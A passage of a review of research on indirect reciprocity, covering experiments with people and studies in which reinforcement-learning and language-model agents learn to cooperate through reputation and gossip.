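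The 80 students varied a great deal. Twenty never helped when they had no public record but often did when they had one. Twelve of these 20 also ignored the recipient's record, so they benefited from other people's indirect reciprocity without practising it. Students who helped mainly for strategic reasons earned more than the rest. Students who ignored recipients' records also earned somewhat more than those who considered them, but this difference was not statistically significant. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that their results cast doubt on the idea that indirect reciprocity evolved because it benefits those who practise it.

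In *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers*, Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) let donors help a stranger, do nothing, or pay to harm the stranger. They found that generosity towards strangers paid off only if people could punish strangers who had been unhelpful.

### Requests from invented travellers

In laboratory experiments, participants see almost nothing about a recipient except their record. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested whether this record matters in an online community of 5.5 million members, who provide a free service to fellow members who are travelling. Providing the service takes some effort.

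Van Apeldoorn and Schram invented eight member profiles, two each for a man and a woman from the Netherlands and a man and a woman from Israel. Both versions had references describing the traveller as a good person, but only one had references from people the traveller had served. Neither had references from anyone who had served the traveller. The researchers sent 189 requests to members around the world.

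Providers immediately accepted 28% of the 96 requests from travellers with a history of service and 13% of the 93 requests from the others. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be between about 4 and 27 percentage points. Travellers with a history of service were also more likely to get any reply (53% compared with 41%). The pattern held for three of the four kinds of traveller, but not for Israeli women, for whom the version with a history got four acceptances and the version without one got five.

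The design separates the effect of past service from the effects of nationality, sex and a generally good character, but it doesn't identify the provider's motive. Van Apeldoorn and Schram acknowledge that providers may simply trust somebody who has served others. A provider who plans to travel might also hope that such a person will return the favour, which would be direct reciprocity. Providers can also earn references of their own by accepting, unlike the Zurich donors without a public record.

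Van Apeldoorn and Schram found no generalized reciprocity, since members who had received more help were no more likely to accept a request. Mujcic and Leibbrandt, in *Indirect Reciprocity and Prosocial Behaviour*, did find it among 316 drivers in an Australian car park. Drivers were more than twice as likely to give way to a waiting car if somebody had just given way to them. But that favour was very recent, whereas van Apeldoorn and Schram counted references that members had collected over their whole time in the community.

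### Signing up where the neighbours can see

A much larger field experiment tested the other side of indirect reciprocity, whether people help more when it will affect their reputation. Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment*, worked with a California electricity company that wanted to prevent blackouts. Residents who volunteered let the company turn down their air conditioning remotely when demand was unusually high. This inconvenienced them somewhat but made the supply more reliable for everyone.

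The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually near the mailboxes. Some asked for a name and unit number, while others asked only for a code that neighbours couldn't identify. Among 1,408 residents, 3.0% signed up when the sheet asked for a code and 8.8% when it asked for a name. The company had earlier paid volunteers $25, which raised participation by an estimated 0.9 percentage points.

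If people sign up to protect their reputation, visibility should matter more where they will keep meeting the same neighbours, and the results fit this prediction.

| | Sign-up with a code | Sign-up with a name |
|---|---|---|
| **Apartment buildings** | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| **Row houses and individual homes** | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| **Owners** | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| **Renters** | 4.5% | 5.9% |

Owners differ from renters in many ways, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. The effect of visibility remained after the researchers adjusted for ethnicity, past electricity use and missed payments.

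Yoeli and colleagues also sent 1,005 residents letters that didn't describe the programme as a public good. They expected visibility to matter less here, because neighbours would have no reason to disapprove of people who stayed out. The sign-up rate was 6.1% with an anonymous code and 8.6% with a name, which was not a significant difference. The gap was smaller than in the main experiment because the anonymous rate was twice as high, while the rate with a name was almost the same. Concern for reputation doesn't explain the higher anonymous rate.

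The experiment shows that people contribute more when neighbours can see who has signed up. It doesn't show that the neighbours did anything for those who signed up, so we can't tell whether residents expected favours, wanted to be liked or feared embarrassment. Roberts and colleagues mention published critiques of the claim that the experiment is evidence of indirect reciprocity.

Visibility also increases contributions only when the audience cares how much people contribute. Yoeli and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which American students contributed a great deal to a public good when their partners in other games could see their contributions. Visibility had no such effect when the experiment was run in Romania, where students did not penalise those who contributed little.

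### Children in a nursery school

Adults may have learned that rewarding generous people is expected of them. *Preschool Children's Behavioral Tendency toward Social Indirect Reciprocity* (Kato-Shimizu, Onishi and colleagues, 2013) looked for the same behaviour among 5- to 6-year-olds at a nursery school in Osaka. The researchers followed 12 children who often helped others. Whenever one of them helped or gave something to a classmate, an observer filmed the helper for ten minutes and recorded what a child who had been within a metre did next.

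For comparison, the observer filmed the same helper for ten minutes on another day, at a similar time and in the same place, with the same bystander nearby, when the helper had not just helped anyone. This produced 283 matched pairs of observations involving 56 bystanders.

Bystanders helped a child they had just seen helping at an estimated twelve or so times the rate in the comparison sessions, after adjusting for how much time the two children usually spent together. They also talked to the helper, touched them or showed them things about twice as often (4.4 times in ten minutes, compared with 2.1). Teachers didn't prompt any of this.

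Kato-Shimizu and colleagues excluded sessions in which the helper also helped the bystander, because the bystander might then have been returning a favour. They got similar results after removing cases where the bystander could have been copying another child, and after limiting the comparison sessions to those in which the bystander was already playing or interacting with the helper.

But the study did not randomly assign when children helped. The observer counted acts such as assisting with a smock or pushing a bicycle, and some activities call for more help than others. If several children are putting on smocks, two of them may help each other because they both need help, not because of what either has seen. The extra friendliness could also mean that bystanders wanted to play with the helper, which would be partner choice.

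### Which rule do people follow?

These experiments show that people favour those who help, but not how people judge someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation, which is where image scoring and standing differ.

In 2001, Milinski and his colleagues published an experiment that tested whether people follow a standing rule or image scoring. They set up 23 groups of six students and added to each a seventh player who was secretly told never to help. The other players sooner or later had to decide whether to help this person. Observers should excuse a refusal to help the seventh player if they follow a standing rule, but not if they follow image scoring.

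Donors who had refused the unhelpful player went without help almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They also refused other people less often, as if to make up for that refusal. They would not have needed to if they had expected others to excuse it. Also showing on screen how the recipient's own past recipients had behaved made no obvious difference, but players had already watched every earlier interaction.

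*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reviews later experiments, which gave mixed results. In the experiment by Ule and colleagues, donors could pay a little for second-order information, but about twice as many players relied only on first-order information as used both. Swakman and colleagues also charged for second-order information, and found that players used it mainly to judge people who had refused to help. They were more willing to help someone who had refused a bad recipient than someone who had refused a good one. Bolton and colleagues found the most cooperation when donors could see second-order information, and their players used it to judge both help and refusals.

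Researchers can also ask people for their opinion. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, gave short scenarios to three groups of 200 people in Japan. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The worker is either someone who willingly covers for others or someone who often takes time off for selfish reasons. The second scenario was about a neighbour asking for advice, and the third about a giving game. Participants rated the person who agreed or refused on a scale from 3 to 15, where 9 is neutral. The table shows the median ratings.

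| | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Night shift** | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| **Advice** | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| **Giving game** | 11 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

People approved of help even when the recipient was bad, and were neutral about refusing to help a bad recipient. Most ratings of these refusals were close to the middle rather than in two clusters, so the neutral median did not come from a disagreement between image scorers, who condemn such refusals, and followers of simple standing, who approve of them.

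None of the four second-order rules fits this pattern. Stern judging, which did best in many simulations, counts helping a bad person as bad, but hardly anyone here judged it that way. The nearest match among the leading eight depends on what "neutral" means. If it means that the donor's reputation doesn't change, so good donors stay good and bad donors stay bad, the match is L1, the standing rule under which helping bad people is also good. L1 is stable under public assessment and recovers quickly from private disagreements.

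But "neutral" could also mean that the donor has a middling reputation, between good and bad. Suppose donors in our running example always help good people and help middling people a fraction p of the time. A donor who helps a bad recipient gives up 1 and gains 5(1 − p) from being good instead of middling. Refusing is worthwhile only if donors help middling people more than 80% of the time. Otherwise the rule has the same weakness as image scoring. We can't tell from the 2020 experiments which meaning is right, because participants knew nothing about the donor's earlier reputation and saw only one decision.

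In *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) have since combined scenario experiments with an evolutionary model. They found that gradually changing reputations can evolve and sustain cooperation, which agrees with the simulations in which graded scores helped several of the leading eight.

### Do people judge their own group more carefully?

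Second-order information takes effort to use, so people might use it only when judging members of their own group, whose reputations matter most to them. Tateishi and Imada tested this with 604 people in Japan. They assigned participants to a "Klee" or "Kandinsky" group according to which artist's paintings they preferred. Each participant rated 16 donors from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). Each donor's recipient had donated in either all or none of the last five rounds.

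Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. They rated donors who helped a good recipient about 4 points higher than donors who helped a bad one. So they used second-order information (the recipient's reputation) in both cases, but it affected their ratings of refusals more.

When donors helped, the recipient's reputation affected these ratings about 6 points more if donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's group than if both belonged to the other group. There was no clear difference when donors refused. People therefore seem to use second-order information for outsiders too, and it isn't clear that they save much effort when judging them.

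The participants' stated willingness to donate did not match their ratings. They were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, which is the opposite of what every leading-eight norm recommends. Tateishi and Imada suggest that participants may have disliked recipients who donated every time, but say they have no clear explanation. Participants had no money at stake when they said how willing they were to give.

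Tateishi and Imada think the 2001 players may have ignored second-order information because they had to follow a game while making their own decisions. In Tateishi and Imada's study, participants judged one donor at a time, with all the facts in front of them. If so, people may excuse a justified refusal when the reason is obvious and rely on image scoring when they are busy, though nobody has tested this directly.

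### Could something other than indirect reciprocity explain the results?

Partner choice predicts that people will favour generous strangers because they hope to work with them. This could explain the nursery-school observations and perhaps the travel requests, but not the Zurich results. There, the computer chose the pairs and hid people's identities, so rewarding a generous person couldn't start a partnership.

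Other findings favour partner choice. Roberts and colleagues report that people contribute more to a group when others can see their contributions, and more still when they know that others will later choose partners. The most generous contributors then get more profitable partnerships. People also try to outdo each other, as partner choice predicts. On charity fundraising pages, men gave more to attractive women after other men had made large donations. In indirect reciprocity, by contrast, a donor only needs a record good enough to attract help, which in Zurich was four out of five.

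Field reports from small communities rarely separate helping people because of their record from helping them in the hope of a return. According to *Multiple Reputations*, studies of the Hadza of Tanzania, the Ache of Paraguay and the Quechua of Peru found that people cooperate more with those known to be generous. But in a community where everybody meets again, they may do so because they expect a generous person to help them later.

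Helping can also signal *quality*, meaning strength, wealth or skill, if only capable people can help a lot. This could explain why, as Roberts and colleagues report, people contribute to a shared project even when their contribution does not affect whether it succeeds. Quality cannot explain much in the laboratory games, where players are anonymous and all have the same options. It is harder to rule out for the travellers, since someone who has served many visitors may also be well organised or well off.

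Milinski describes an experiment by Semmann and colleagues that separates concern for future help from the wish to look good whenever somebody is watching. Twenty groups of six played a public goods game in which each player had two pseudonyms. Players used only one of these names in a helping game as well, so a bad reputation under that name could follow them there. They contributed much more to the public goods game under that name. They were playing the same game with the same people under both names, so an audience alone doesn't explain the difference.

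In a related experiment, rounds of the public goods game alternated with rounds of a helping game. Players who had not contributed received less help in the next round. Contributions stayed high until players learned there would be no more helping rounds, and then collapsed.

A recent meta-analysis also suggests that people treat a good reputation as permission to behave less well. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants on *moral licensing*, in which people behave less well after doing something good. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about half a standard deviation when somebody was watching and practically zero when nobody was. An audience should not matter so much if people were only satisfying their own conscience. The Zurich students who helped four times out of five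 may also have been relying on their good reputation when they refused. However, these results don't show whether a good reputation brings people help or partners, because people could behave this way in either case.

Reputation may also matter less in established groups than other ways of enforcing cooperation. *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment* (Foster, Postma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73 estimates from studies of borrowers jointly responsible for a loan. Measures related to punishment had the strongest association with repayment, while results for reciprocity and partner choice were mixed. The studies varied widely. They also don't test whether people help strangers, because borrowers in such groups usually deal with each other repeatedly.

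None of these explanations accounts for the Zurich donors, who helped 32% of the time when neither side had a public record. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, discuss several possibilities, including that people allow for the chance that a seemingly anonymous encounter isn't. In our running example, suppose a donor who refuses loses 5 in future help if the refusal becomes known. Helping is then worthwhile if the chance of a refusal becoming known is more than one in five. People used to living among neighbours and colleagues may doubt that the chance is zero, even when an experimenter says so.

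The same argument complicates the evidence for indirect reciprocity. The Zurich donors gained nothing by favouring generous recipients, but outside the laboratory, being kind to generous people often leads to friendships and partnerships. The donors may have brought the habit of favouring generous people into the experiment. Their behaviour would still be indirect reciprocity, since they paid to reward help given to others, but partner choice could explain it.

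## Can artificial agents learn to cooperate through reputation?

Unlike people, artificial agents can start an experiment without any habits, so researchers can use them to test whether reputation alone leads self-interested learners to help each other. The agents in these studies are small programs that learn a single game from scratch, unlike agents built on language models, which have already learned from human writing.

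A *reinforcement-learning* agent learns by trial and error. In a common method called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate, Q(o, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation o. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. After each action it corrects the estimate:

new Q(o, a) = old Q(o, a) + α × [r + γ × (best estimate for the next situation) − old Q(o, a)].

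Here r is the reward the agent has just received and α is the speed of learning. The *discount factor* γ is the weight the agent gives to future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the next step counts as 0.9 now.

In the donation game, helping lowers r immediately, but any return comes later, and only if other agents take reputations into account. Suppose agents both give and receive in every encounter, and a share x of them discriminate. Helping a good recipient then loses c and brings an expected γbx at the next encounter. In our running example, with γ = 0.99, this is worthwhile only if x is above about 20%. But learners start out acting roughly at random, so x is close to zero. Each finds that helping loses 1 and brings nothing back, so it starts to refuse. Once everyone refuses, no agent can gain by changing alone.

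### Learning to use reputations

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to combine reinforcement learning with the theory of reputation. Ten Q-learners played a two-sided donation game while a central observer labelled everyone by stern judging. Evolutionary models predict at least 70% cooperation in such a population when the benefit is five times the cost, but the learners did hardly better than they did under a useless norm that labelled everybody bad. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

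Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with fixed discriminators. When two of the ten agents were fixed, the learners reliably began to discriminate too. This fits the estimate above, because a learner meets one of the two fixed agents in 2/9 of its encounters, which makes a good label worth about 1.1, slightly more than the cost of helping. With only one fixed agent, a good label would be worth about 0.55.

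Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, made the learners' task easier in another way. Each agent attributed the help it received, or didn't receive, to its own last act as donor. This is a sensible guess if the last act determines an agent's label, but the designers built it in, so the agents didn't have to learn the connection themselves.

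One study focused mainly on fairness between a majority of 45 agents and a minority of 5. The norm could judge dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups, and fairness was defined as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. Some norms that treated the groups differently allowed an outcome in which majority agents helped only each other and minority agents helped nobody. Several norms that were fair and cooperative in theory did much worse once agents had to learn, even when the benefit of helping was ten times the cost. Stern judging did only slightly worse, but with smaller benefits its outcome depended heavily on how many agents started out inclined to discriminate.

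These difficulties concern how learners reach cooperation, not whether it would last. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, proved that learned cooperation is stable under all of the leading eight norms if

γ > c/b,

provided that agents almost always know each other's reputations and rarely act at random. "Stable" means that small disturbances to the agents' estimates die away. The condition is the earlier one with x = 1, since everyone else already discriminates. In our example, agents only have to value a reward at the next encounter at more than a fifth of the same reward now.

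For image scoring, the condition is γq > c/b, where γ measures the agents' patience and q is the probability of knowing a recipient's reputation. Nowak and Sigmund's threshold is the same but without γ. If c/b is 0.2 and agents know a quarter of reputations, γ must be above 0.8. But Geng and colleagues required their agents to refuse bad recipients and let them learn only how to treat good ones. This ruled out the usual weakness of image scoring, which is that a donor does better by also helping bad recipients.

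In simulations, agents that began by refusing to help anyone could learn the strategy that goes with each of the eight norms. Chance helped them stop refusing, because an agent that learns from a small batch of encounters gets noisy estimates, which occasionally make helping look better than refusing. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so agents that learn from larger batches keep refusing for longer. It isn't clear why these agents succeeded where those in the 2021 paper failed, since both groups were patient enough. The later agents learned ten times as fast and explored much more at first, but neither paper shows whether that explains their success.

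Agents can also cooperate for reasons unrelated to reputation. Geng and colleagues analysed two identical learners in a donation game without reputations, where refusing always gives a higher payoff. In our example, if the two start with high enough expectations and explore less than 55% of the time, they can keep helping most of the time because their estimates are too inaccurate for them to learn that refusing is better. An experiment on reputation therefore needs a comparison group without it.

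### Making reputation part of the reward

If agents can't learn the benefit of a good reputation, a designer can build in a motivation to care about reputation. McKee, Hughes and colleagues did this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021). Both their agents and groups of people cooperated in Clean Up, a public goods game, when they could identify each other but not when they were anonymous. The model assumes a concern for reputation, so it doesn't explain how agents might acquire one.

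Anastassacos and colleagues based part of each agent's reward on the payoff it would have got from playing against itself. In our example, an agent that helps its own copy earns 4, and one that refuses earns 0. If this imagined game makes up more than a fifth of the reward, always helping earns more than always refusing, even if nobody ever helps in return. In their combined tests, the imagined game made up at least two fifths of the reward.

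This raised cooperation to at most 75%, because agents still had to agree on what the labels meant. Some helped those labelled good, while others helped those labelled bad. Making just 5% of the population fixed discriminators settled which label meant what and raised cooperation above 90%. Cooperating was much harder when agents also had to learn how to judge each other. Even with half the population fixed, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the imagined game raised this to 80%, and the learners usually settled on image scoring.

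Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with both fixed agents and fixed norms. Their method is called LR2, for "Learning with Reputation Reward". They placed 400 agents on a grid, each playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Every agent had two neural networks, one to choose between cooperating and defecting and one to give each neighbour a score from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation was a running average of the scores it received, and its reward was

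game payoff × [β + (1 − β) × own reputation],

where β is the part of the payoff that doesn't depend on reputation.

Each agent's scoring network learned from that agent's own game payoffs. After the agents had adjusted their behaviour to the scores, each one calculated how its scores had changed its neighbours' behaviour and whether that had raised its payoffs. It was also penalised for disagreeing with other agents' scores. A small penalty produced the most cooperation, while a large one could do harm.

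Nobody told the agents to give cooperators high scores, but they learned to. In one set of runs, defectors ended up with average reputations below 0.1, and cooperators with about 0.75 even when the temptation to defect was strongest. What the designers supplied was the value of a high score. Suppose β is 0.5 and agents have learned to give helpers a reputation of 1 and refusers 0. In our running example, a player's rewards become:

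| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 4 | −1 |
| **Player refuses** | 2.5 | 0 |

Refusing a helper used to earn 5 and now earns 2.5. So if the others help, helping is better, even if none of them treats anyone differently because of reputation.

Ren and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting agents see reputations without changing their rewards. If we convert their payoffs into benefits and costs, the average cooperation rates were:

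| | Benefit 11 times the cost | Benefit about 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **No reputations** | 0% | 0% |
| **Agents see reputations** | 95% | 0% |
| **Reputation also changes the reward** | 100% | 98% |

Information about reputation alone was enough for agents to cooperate when helping required very little sacrifice, but in the harder game nearly all the cooperation depended on the altered reward. Agents also kept the same four neighbours throughout, so direct reciprocity could explain some of the 95% cooperation.

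### Gossip and the reach of a reputation

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, added reputation to the reward too, but their main question was how far opinions should travel. Each agent holds a private opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1, and updates it in three steps:

1. When it sees another agent do something good or bad, it moves its opinion of that agent towards 1 or −1. If it sees nothing relevant, its opinion stays the same.
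2. It replaces its opinion with the average opinion of all agents within a certain distance, called the broadcast radius, including itself. With a radius of zero, it keeps its own opinion. With an unlimited radius, everyone's opinions count.
3. The system averages the whole population's opinions of each agent over a number of recent updates. This average is the agent's reputation, and the agent receives it as a reward on top of its payoff from the game.

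The agents learned only how to act. The rules for what counts as good or bad were fixed, and agents always passed on their opinions honestly.

In the first game, 15 agents played 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma at tables of five, with new tables drawn at random each round. Each agent chose one action toward everyone at its table. Observers approved of agents that cooperated. An observer that cooperated disapproved of agents that defected, but two defectors did not judge each other.

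Agents without reputations consistently defected, while agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Setting the radius to 5, 10 or unlimited made little difference, although learning was slowest and least consistent with the unlimited radius. Wu and Silva suggest that gossip added little because each agent saw four others per round and soon knew most of the population first-hand.

The reward may also explain the cooperation. At every radius, an agent's reward included the opinions of the entire population, so a bad reputation lowered a defector's reward whether or not its next partners had heard about it. Among cooperators, a cooperator with a reputation of 1 receives 2 from the game plus 1 for its reputation, or 3 in total, while a persistent defector receives 3 from the game minus 1 for its reputation, or 2. Cooperating therefore earns more even if the others ignore reputations.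 The agents also couldn't refuse to help one bad group member while helping the rest, so 95% cooperation isn't evidence that they had learned to discriminate between partners.

The second game, Harvest, is closer to a real shared resource. Ten agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow back faster where more of them are left, and never grow back in a patch that agents have stripped bare. An agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from the game. In earlier work without reputations, agents first stripped the fields and later learned to use the beam to remove competitors.

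The rules for judging were more elaborate here. Observers approved of an agent that stood next to one of the last two apples in view without eating it, and disapproved of one that ate it. If an observer could see no apples at all, it lowered its opinion of every agent in sight, regardless of who had eaten them. Observers also disapproved of firing at an agent in good standing, but not at one with a bad reputation.

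Without reputations, the average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to roughly 50 as agents learned to strip the fields. With reputations, it rose above 110, whatever the radius. The radius had more effect on the other outcomes:

| | No gossip | Local gossip (radius 5) | Gossip reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apples per agent** | lowest of the three | in between | highest |
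| **How late in the game apples were still available** | earliest, and varied greatly between runs | later | latest |
| **Equality of harvests** | about the same as without reputations | about the same as with no gossip | lower |
| **Agents in play rather than timed out** | high | high | slightly lower |
| **Share of beams aimed at agents with bad reputations** | lower | lower | highest |

When gossip reached everyone, an agent with a bad reputation couldn't escape it. Wu and Silva suggest that other agents may have taken such an agent out of play so often that it couldn't repair its reputation, which would explain the lower equality. Local gossip kept most of the gain in sustainability without this drawback.

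The agents discovered how to manage the fields, since nobody programmed a harvesting strategy. But the designers decided which acts counted as restraint and made a reputation for restraint rewarding in itself. The reward formula was the same in all three versions, so the differences that appeared as the radius changed are better evidence for the effect of gossip.

### Learning from the game alone

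Some designers leave the game's reward unchanged instead of adding a direct reward for cooperation. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), for instance, reputation affects how much agents learn from their neighbours. Two other methods from 2026 address the original difficulty, that a learner can't easily trace a reward back to the help that earned it.

Ordinary learners try an action many times and compare the average results, but the effect of one good deed is hard to detect among everything else that happens. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, call this the "influence attribution problem". Their learner instead fits a small neural network to the observed behaviour of each of the other agents and uses these networks to simulate the game. It can then calculate how a slight change in its own behaviour would alter its total reward.

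Suppose donors can give any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then reports on the donor. Along the simplest route, giving slightly more changes the donor's reward, per unit given, by

Giving changes the donor's payoff by −c + b × (effect of giving on the recipient's report) × (effect of the report on the donor's reputation) × (effect of that reputation on what the next donor gives), where c is what a donor gives up and b is what a recipient gains.

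If these three effects are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, the result in our example is −1 + 5 × 0.72 = 2.6, so the learner should give more. If the next donor ignores reputations, the last effect is 0 and the result is −1, so the learner should give less. There are many longer routes, because a report also changes how its subject fares, which affects how that person treats others, and so on. Standard software for training neural networks adds up the effects of all the routes in a single calculation.

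In the main test, the learner played with one agent that always refused and one whose generosity increased with both its own reputation and its partner's. The learner had to decide how much to give and what to report. It reached 99% of the reference payoff for full cooperation, as much as when it had direct access to the others' rules. It also learned to use its reports to raise the second agent's reputation, because that agent would then give more. Three standard methods failed to learn any response to reputation, and so did LR2, even though it adds reputation to the reward.

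However, these agents could meet repeatedly, so direct reciprocity may have contributed. Preventing any pair from meeting twice gives a better test of indirect reciprocity. Under that condition, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the reference. It still gave different amounts to recipients with different reputations, but it reported the same thing about everybody.

A learner can discover from gradients alone that a good reputation is worth having, without a bonus for having one. But Lin and colleagues gave their learner opponents with fixed rules, some of which already rewarded a good reputation. The method therefore shows how a newcomer can learn to fit into such a community, but it doesn't show how a population of learners could create one.

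Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, attempted the harder task with a method called COOPER, in which ten agents on a social network learn to judge and to act at the same time. Each agent scores every other agent from −1 to 1, and three connected neural networks handle these scores. The first combines the agent's scores with its neighbours', the second chooses an action, and the third revises the partner's score after the encounter, using their last two encounters.

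All three networks learn from the game's payoffs. During training, the action network receives the revised scores, so the payoffs can also correct the two networks that produced those scores. A score has no fixed meaning, and agents get no reward just for having a high one. However, the designers built in the memory of two encounters, honest sharing of scores, and a pull towards the neighbours' average opinion, which limits disagreement.

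Song and colleagues first placed one COOPER agent among nine that refused to help anyone with a score of 0.5 or less. On their own, the nine would all have refused to help each other. The COOPER agent learned to help often enough to pass their threshold, and they began to help it. It then gave them higher scores, which spread through the network until they also helped each other. In a mixed population, the COOPER agent helped unconditional helpers slightly less than it helped others, since they would help it anyway, but still enough to protect its reputation.

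When all ten agents used COOPER, they learned to cooperate even when the benefit was only about 1.7 times the cost. When the benefit was five times the cost, they cooperated more than LR2 agents, while ordinary learners ended up refusing to help. Song and colleagues attribute LR2's lower cooperation to its reward formula. An agent that helps and gets nothing back has a negative payoff, and a good reputation makes that loss larger. In our example with β = 0.5, the agent loses 1 with a perfect reputation but only 0.5 with the worst. Early in learning, when help often goes unreturned, this discourages the agents with the best reputations from helping.

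COOPER agents cooperated less without gossip, and not at all when they couldn't revise scores after their own encounters. In a more complex game, where two agents collect coins on a grid, the improvement was only moderate.

It is less clear whether the agents learned indirect reciprocity. On a network where everyone was connected, agents tended to refuse partners they had helped before and help partners they had refused. On a network with a few well-connected hubs, agents with few connections helped only some of the time if both sides had cooperated last time, and always helped otherwise. These patterns look more like taking turns than rewarding helpers, and they are unlike any of the leading eight. They describe only how agents responded to their own past dealings with a partner, so gossip may have influenced the agents in ways the patterns don't show. But if a partner who refused last time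 is more likely to get help than one who cooperated, cooperation must depend on something other than a simple preference for partners with a good record.

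## Do language-model agents cooperate when they can judge and gossip?

Language models have learned from human writing, which is full of praise, blame and gossip, so agents built on them don't have to discover the value of a reputation by trial and error. In a typical experiment, researchers write a *prompt* that describes the game, the agent's goal and what the agent knows about its partner. The model replies with a decision and usually a short explanation. The model doesn't change during the game, so an agent can adapt only to what appears in its prompt, such as a record of earlier rounds.

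### Generosity across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a donation game in which donors could give any share of their resources and recipients got twice that amount. No two agents met twice. Before deciding, a donor saw what share the recipient had last given and to whom, what that partner had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading those of the survivors. Each run lasted ten generations and used the same model for all agents. Each model had five runs.

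Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more generous over the generations, agents using GPT-4o grew less generous, and those using Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Cooperation failed in two of the five Claude runs. In those two runs, the first generation gave an average of 44% and 47% of its resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. But even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would be the two with the least generous starts one time in ten.

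In another version, donors could also spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Claude agents ended up richer when donors had this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. Information about earlier partners therefore helped, but not necessarily by letting donors excuse justified refusals. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation gave more to recipients whose last partner had been generous. A recipient who had given 30% to a partner known for giving 10% would get about 13 percentage points less than one who had given the same to a partner known for giving 80%. A standing rule would be more lenient towards the first recipient. The strategy seems to have used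 the longer record to judge how generous everyone was.

The trend across generations may also have depended little on which strategies succeeded. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were less generous, so each model may have shifted the strategies toward its own usual level of generosity. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem by including a comparison without selection, although its agents play a market game whose rules they don't know.

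### Reputations in words

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents form and share their own opinions of each other. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner in words, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay connected to it. An agent that judges its partner favourably or unfavourably can gossip to another agent, which may then revise its own opinion and drop a connection.

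Twenty agents using GPT-4o mini played the Prisoner's Dilemma, chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and made investments that a partner could exploit. The table shows how often they cooperated towards the end.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputations and gossip** | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| **Reputations without gossip** | 90% | 81% | 96% |
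| **Gossip without reputations** | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| **Neither** | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added no more than four points once agents tracked each other's reputations from their own encounters. In the energy game, about 90% of the gossip was positive, which can help agents find good partners but does little to warn them about bad ones. People in laboratory studies, by contrast, tend to gossip about defectors.

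RepuNet doesn't isolate indirect reciprocity. The agents could choose their partners and meet them again, so partner choice and direct reciprocity could both have contributed to cooperation. The prompts also made some agents prosocial from the start.

### ALIGN: reports about strangers

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, removed these complications. In their system, ALIGN, every agent's prompt describes it as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and no two agents meet twice. Each encounter has an *actor*, who makes a decision, and a *witness*, who sees it and publishes a message about it. Everyone else is the *audience* and knows only what the witness wrote. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness.

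The witness chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of up to 150 words. The message stays in a public log, which agents read alongside their own memories before making later decisions. The prompt warns donors that the message may affect how others treat them, but it doesn't tell agents to cooperate.

Zhu and colleagues first worked out when such agents should help. They looked for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, whatever has happened so far.

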